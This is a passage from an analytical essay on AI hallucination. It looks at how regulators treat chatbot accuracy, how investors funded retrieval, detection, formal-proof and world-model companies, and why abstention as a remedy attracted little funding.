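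Li and colleagues think this emphasis on accuracy can backfire. As a system becomes more accurate, people trust it more and check it less, so the remaining errors may do more harm. They also object that a true answer can still mislead or manipulate. These are fair warnings about relying on accuracy alone, but they are less helpful to someone like Holmen, whose complaint is that the answer was false.

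"Accuracy" means different things in law and in testing. In data protection law, it concerns whether information about a person is true. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" has given no false information, so it hasn't broken the rule, but it gets no credit on a test scored for accuracy. A regulator who relies on ordinary test scores could therefore push developers toward the guessing that Kalai and colleagues blame for fabrication.

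OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators results from PersonQA, its test of questions about people, on which models scored between 15.5% and 70%, with an average of 41%. The regulators took this as a sign of "relatively low" accuracy in what the models say about people. This comes close to treating every question a model didn't get right as a false answer, when models leave some questions unanswered.

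Other figures from OpenAI also fit the question poorly. When asked how accurate ChatGPT was about individuals, the company first cited a study that put the chatbot's hallucination rate at 3%. The regulators noticed that the study tested how well the model summarised a document, which means it was given the facts.

They gave more weight to GPT-5's low error rates on later tests such as FActScore, in which it wrote short biographies. A count of false claims is a better measure for a regulator because it does not treat an abstention as an error. However, OpenAI described the subjects as notable people. Models have the most information about famous people, so these rates may greatly understate the errors about a private person in Trondheim.

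Publishing error rates and showing sources are worthwhile whatever causes the errors, because users can act on either without knowing why language models make them. Orders to clean the training data or correct a stored fact work only against errors that come from that data or that fact.

Neither noyb, in its complaint for Holmen, nor the Canadian regulators, in their findings on accuracy, ask for tests that give models credit for abstaining. The Swedish data protection authority comes closer, since according to Li and colleagues it names confidence thresholds, along with retrieval and human review, as a way to reduce hallucinations. A threshold makes a chatbot more cautious, as penalties for wrong answers are meant to do, but a company can add a threshold to its product and still choose its models by accuracy alone.

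noyb had already described the missing behavior in 2024, when it objected that ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday instead of admitting that it lacked the date. It just didn't make this a separate demand. The GDPR obliges companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, and a regulator could argue that training a chatbot to decline such questions is one of those steps. To enforce that, it would need to know how often the chatbot invents an answer about an obscure person and how often it declines. OpenAI has published this kind of breakdown for SimpleQA, so the request would hardly be unreasonable.

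## Who paid for which remedies, and did the explanations decide it?

Regulators can demand remedies without paying for them, but investors have put about $1.6 billion into five companies that promise more reliable AI. The figure for AMI Labs, one of the five, comes from Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), and the others come from the companies' announcements.

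| Company | Product | Money raised | When |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Pinecone | A database for retrieval | $128 million | 2022 and 2023 |
| Vectara | Retrieval, plus software that detects errors | $53.5 million | By July 2024 |
| Contextual AI | Retrieval systems for large companies | $80 million | 2024 |
| Harmonic | Mathematics with formally checked proofs | $295 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| AMI Labs | World models, a different kind of AI system | $1.03 billion | March 2026 |

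If explanations decided where this money went, each explanation should have come before the product it supports, and funders should cite it as a reason for paying. Investors who accepted one explanation should also have avoided remedies that depend on a different one.

### Retrieval companies started out in search

Pinecone sells a vector database, which stores each passage of text as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. The product launched in 2021, before ChatGPT. When Pinecone announced a $28 million funding round in 2022, its customers were using the database to search files, rank social media feeds and manage security alerts. In the announcement, Pinecone said that "the future of search is vector search" but didn't mention fabrication.

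In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Pinecone raised another $100 million at a valuation of $750 million, up from $168 million, according to Fortune (2023). This time the lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, did explain why models make things up. In *Investing in Pinecone*, Levine, Talluri and Bornstein (2023) wrote that the information a user needs is often "simply not in the training set", so the model gives the most probable answer instead.

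They imagined asking a model for Apple's latest quarterly gross margin and getting the answer $63 billion, calculated as revenue of $95 billion minus costs of $25 billion. The revenue figure is out of date, both figures belong to some other company, and the subtraction is wrong. A database containing Apple's accounts would correct the figures but not the subtraction.

Levine and colleagues had other reasons to invest. They considered fine-tuning expensive and too inflexible to keep up with new data, and Pinecone's paying customers had increased eightfold in three months, to about 1,600. That growth alone could have persuaded an investor with no interest in hallucination. They were announcing a deal they had already made, so we can't tell whether the explanation persuaded them or was just a good way to introduce the announcement.

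In its press release for the same round, Pinecone promised "long-term memory for AI" and didn't mention hallucination. By September 2023, it had published a release about working with Amazon's cloud business to solve "hallucination challenges". The missing-facts explanation therefore can't be why Pinecone built its product, though it may have helped the search company present that product as something every chatbot needed.

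Vectara changed its message in a similar way. According to BigDATAwire (April 2025), Vectara's chief executive, Amr Awadallah, believes that language models are subject to the limits on text compression in Claude Shannon's information theory. This explanation suits a retrieval company, because a model that has lost a detail can read it again in a document. But Vectara launched in October 2022 with what it called neural search. According to VentureBeat, it later renamed the technology "grounded search", which the wider market came to know as retrieval-augmented generation. Awadallah may have held this view all along, but the company originally sold its product as a better search engine.

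Contextual AI is a harder case. Its chief executive, Douwe Kiela, helped to develop retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) at Facebook in 2020. Google Cloud's *Contextual AI*, a customer story, presents hallucinations as the reason Kiela founded the company. If that is right, concern about fabrication came before the company but after RAG. When Contextual AI announced its $80 million funding round, it mentioned hallucinations only once, as something customers in "high-stakes settings" won't tolerate, and didn't say what causes them. It criticized rival retrieval systems, which it called "Frankenstein's RAG" and contrasted with its own approach of training the whole system together.

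Nvidia's *From RAG to Richness* emphasises a different advantage, that retrieval can update a model "continuously and cost-effectively" with a company's own files and other new information. Nvidia's investment arm took part in Contextual AI's funding round. One of Contextual AI's customers, the chipmaker Qualcomm, wanted its engineers to be able to search tens of thousands of technical documents. Many of those documents are presumably private, and a language model would need access to them to answer questions about them, so Qualcomm would have had a reason to buy retrieval even if models never made anything up.

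### A seller's guide to the causes

A company with one product might be expected to offer one cause. In its guide to hallucinations, Pinecone lists four:

- The model misreads the input.
- Random decoding picks unsuitable words.
- The model learned from real text but has to continue from its own output, so errors can build up. Researchers call this exposure bias.
- The model relies on what it memorised in training instead of the text it has been given, which Pinecone calls "parametric knowledge bias".

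The last of these is almost the opposite of the investors' explanation. Levine and colleagues blamed facts that the model had never learned, while Pinecone's guide blames the model's excessive reliance on what it has learned. That cause is also awkward for a retrieval company to emphasise, because a model with this fault could ignore the documents that the database supplies.

In the guide's example, a model was given the statement "Since 2022 penguins are green" but still described penguins as black and white. When a stricter prompt told it to treat the statement as the truth, it answered that penguins are green. Pinecone counts this as a success, and it is one if the aim is to make the model follow its sources. But the answer is false, and a model that faithfully follows its documents will repeat their mistakes.

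Pinecone also says that more random decoding goes with more hallucination. To illustrate the effect of temperature, it asked a model three times at a temperature of 1 and three times at zero whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon. The replies at 1 differed in wording and those at zero were the same, but all six were correct. The test shows that temperature affects variety and provides no evidence about fabrication.

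The guide also warns that models "love to guess answers", even when they have documents to read. It suggests telling them to say "I don't know" if the documents don't contain the answer. Pinecone admits that this doesn't solve the problem but says it helps. The company gave away this remedy, a single sentence in a prompt, and could charge only for its database.

### "Hallucination-free" mathematics

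Harmonic's model, Aristotle, writes proofs in Lean so that software can check every step. When Harmonic announced a $75 million funding round in September 2024, it said its approach overcame two limitations of other AI systems by eliminating hallucinations through formal verification and by generating its own examples to avoid a shortage of training data. Harmonic later advertised Aristotle as the only model built from the start to be "hallucination-free".

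One of Harmonic's investors, Index Ventures, did name a cause. In *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap*, Hammer wrote for the firm that AI has problems such as hallucination and weak reasoning because it "reflects the internet", which offers a lot of information but little structured reasoning. This supports Harmonic's second selling point, better training examples. It has little to do with the first, because Lean rejects an invalid step whether the model guessed it, copied it from a bad web page or chose it at random.

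The show notes for Summation's *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence*, a podcast interview with Harmonic's founders, draw another contrast, between "probabilistic guesses" and formal logic. This sounds more like the explanation that blames randomness, but the product is the same. Since both explanations have been used to justify it, neither is likely to be the reason for it.

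Harmonic's founders seem to have started with an interest in mathematics rather than a concern about fabrication, and freedom from hallucination came with the method they chose for doing mathematics. According to Hammer, Tenev and Achim were fascinated by the idea of using AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward. Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About* adds that they had noticed the growing community of mathematicians using Lean, and that they also wanted to verify safety-critical software.

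Harmonic's valuation rose from $325 million in September 2024 to $1.45 billion in November 2025. Its promise about hallucinations hardly changed, but its results improved. In 2024 it reported 90% on MiniF2F, a test of formal mathematics, and by the later funding round its system Aristotle had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Harmonic's announcement, a partner at Ribbit Capital, which led that round, credited the company's "tremendous technical achievements." The higher valuation looks more like a response to performance than to a theory of why models make errors.

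The company has since had to defend the need for its remedy. When Nvidia joined the round, Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) noted that ordinary language models were doing increasingly well in mathematics contests. Harmonic replied that there was still a large market for systems that can prove their answers are right. This is reasonable, since a customer designing a chip may want proof even from a model that seldom errs. But proof checkers can't confirm facts such as Kalai's birthday, and customers no longer need a specialist company to get Lean-checked proofs, since Anthropic and OpenAI have now released them too.

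### A billion dollars for a different architecture

AMI Labs is the strongest candidate for a case in which an explanation attracted money. LeCun argued in 2024 that language models "cannot be made factual", then founded the company to build something else. It raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion excluding the new money.

AMI Labs' statement of its purpose does not include LeCun's argument about fabrication, however. The company calls generative models "astonishingly successful" at language, but objects that they work badly on data from cameras and other sensors, much of which is unpredictable. A video model wastes computation if it tries to predict every leaf on a tree, so a world model is meant to predict an abstract description of the scene that leaves out such details. IBM quotes LeCun making the same point about the unpredictability of the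 world. The argument concerns robots and factories, and it would hold even if chatbots made no factual errors.

IBM also reports that World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion for its own work on world models. Investors therefore seem to have backed world models for reasons that didn't depend on LeCun's calculation of how errors multiply.

AMI's partner Nabla, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, did bring up hallucinations. In December 2025, it listed them among the "structural constraints" of language models that make it hard to let AI make medical decisions by itself (Nabla, 2025). Nabla was not a neutral judge, since LeCun had invested in it and its chief executive was leaving to run AMI. But it still planned to keep using language models alongside world models, which suggests that it considered the constraints manageable.

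When AMI's funding arrived three months later, Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) no longer mentioned hallucinations in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*. They described language models as "systems based on probability" that can struggle with deterministic reasoning and with simulating how a situation will develop. Others do hope that world models will help with fabrication, and Quanta Magazine describes robust, verifiable ones as a plausible tool for "extinguishing AI hallucinations". But the company didn't offer this as a reason, so it is hard to argue that investors paid a billion dollars for it.

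### Backing several remedies at once

Some investors funded several remedies with very different justifications. Nvidia invested in Contextual AI, Harmonic and AMI Labs. Greycroft, which led Contextual AI's round, and Jeff Bezos' investment office both backed Contextual AI and AMI Labs. Samsung's investment arm backed Vectara, and Samsung later invested in AMI Labs.

An investor convinced that language models can't be repaired would have little reason to invest in a company that repairs them with documents, but one who doesn't know which explanation is right might sensibly invest in several companies. Nvidia has a further reason to do so, because all these companies need computing power and it sells the chips. The overlap suggests that investors didn't commit to any single explanation, though it doesn't prove that they ignored the explanations.

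### Detection sells without a diagnosis

A customer can use an error detector without a theory of why errors occur. Vectara sells one alongside its retrieval service. It also introduced Mockingbird, a language model it had trained to answer from retrieved documents with fewer hallucinations. In May 2025 it added a "Hallucination Corrector", described in SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025). These additions are sensible, but they count against the simplest version of Awadallah's explanation, in which lost detail is the whole problem. If it were, a model given the documents would make few errors for a detector to find or a corrector to fix.

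Vectara also gives away a version of its detector, which it said in 2024 had passed 100,000 downloads, and publishes a leaderboard of models' hallucination rates. It says thousands of people use these tools. That seems to conflict with Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which said hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction", but the two may be describing different kinds of test. Vectara checks whether an answer is consistent with a supplied text, which buyers of retrieval systems need to know. Its leaderboard doesn't measure how often a model invents a birthday when it has no text to consult, and a developer whose model does this often has little reason to publicise a test that measures it.

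Sellers can also fit a new explanation to the remedies they already recommend. Pratik Bhavsar of Galileo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, called the mathematics in Kalai and colleagues' preprint "solid", then argued that retrieval and step-by-step reasoning were already working around its theoretical limits. This is partly true of errors that come from missing facts, but neither method changes the tests that, according to the preprint, reward guessing.

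### Counting the research

Counting research papers by remedy might show whether scientists spread their effort differently from investors, but the surveys don't support such a count. Lamba and colleagues found 157 candidate articles published between 2020 and 2025. They removed 45 in a first screening and another 58 because the full text was unavailable. They kept 30 as good examples of different methods, so a count of the retrieval papers among them would reflect the surveyors' choices.

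Their main search terms also referred to hallucination, factual inconsistency and reliability, words that a paper about teaching models to decline questions might not use. Even with a complete collection, the totals would depend on how one sorted the papers. Wei and colleagues, for example, used reinforcement learning to train a model to abstain and tested it with and without retrieved documents, so their paper could reasonably go under three headings.

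Alansari and Luqman sort remedies into prompting, retrieval, reasoning, and changes to the model or its training. An earlier survey they describe uses prompting, retrieval, self-refinement and decoding. Neither gives abstention its own main category. This is weak evidence that researchers neglected it, since abstention can be taught by training or requested in a prompt. But a count based on the usual categories would hide abstention, the remedy that the argument about scoring recommends.

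Alansari and Luqman compare their work with eleven earlier surveys and judge that four of those classify remedies without analysing what causes hallucinations. Lamba and colleagues compare ten surveys and also find four that cover remedies but not causes, including two of the same ones. Engineers often test whether a remedy helps before anyone knows why, and there is nothing wrong with that. But these surveys are another sign that researchers can give a remedy plenty of attention without giving much to the explanation behind it.

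### Why abstention had fewer buyers

Commercial differences between the remedies explain the spending better than the theories do. Retrieval doesn't require retraining the model, so a start-up can sell it to a company that uses somebody else's model. It also gives the customer current information and access to private files. A start-up can sell detection separately too, and can point to each error the product catches.

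Abstention has none of these advantages. A start-up can add an instruction to say "I don't know", as Pinecone suggests, but so can its customers. Improving the model's judgement about when to say it usually requires training, which is mostly the developer's job. The developer may then lose users who wanted an answer, and may rank lower on leaderboards that count only right answers. So the explanation based on scoring could attract a lot of attention, and be published in *Nature*, without creating an obvious product for investors to fund.

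Funding announcements exaggerate this imbalance, however, because they cover money that goes to start-ups but not what large developers spend on their own models. OpenAI and Google have both released models that abstain far more than their predecessors or rivals. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much that training cost, or whether it exceeded the $261.5 million that investors put into the three retrieval companies in these rounds.

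Sociologists of science use the term "undone science" for research that could benefit the public but that nobody with money has much reason to fund. A direct test of the scoring explanation is a better candidate than abstention in general, which no longer fits because developers are working on it. Researchers have yet to run this test, which would involve training the same base model under both kinds of scoring. It would be expensive, and every competitor could use the findings. A retrieval company would gain nothing from it, and a large developer might learn that its own targets had been making its products less reliable. A public research agency would have neither problem, but it would need access to a capable base model and enough computing power to train it twice.
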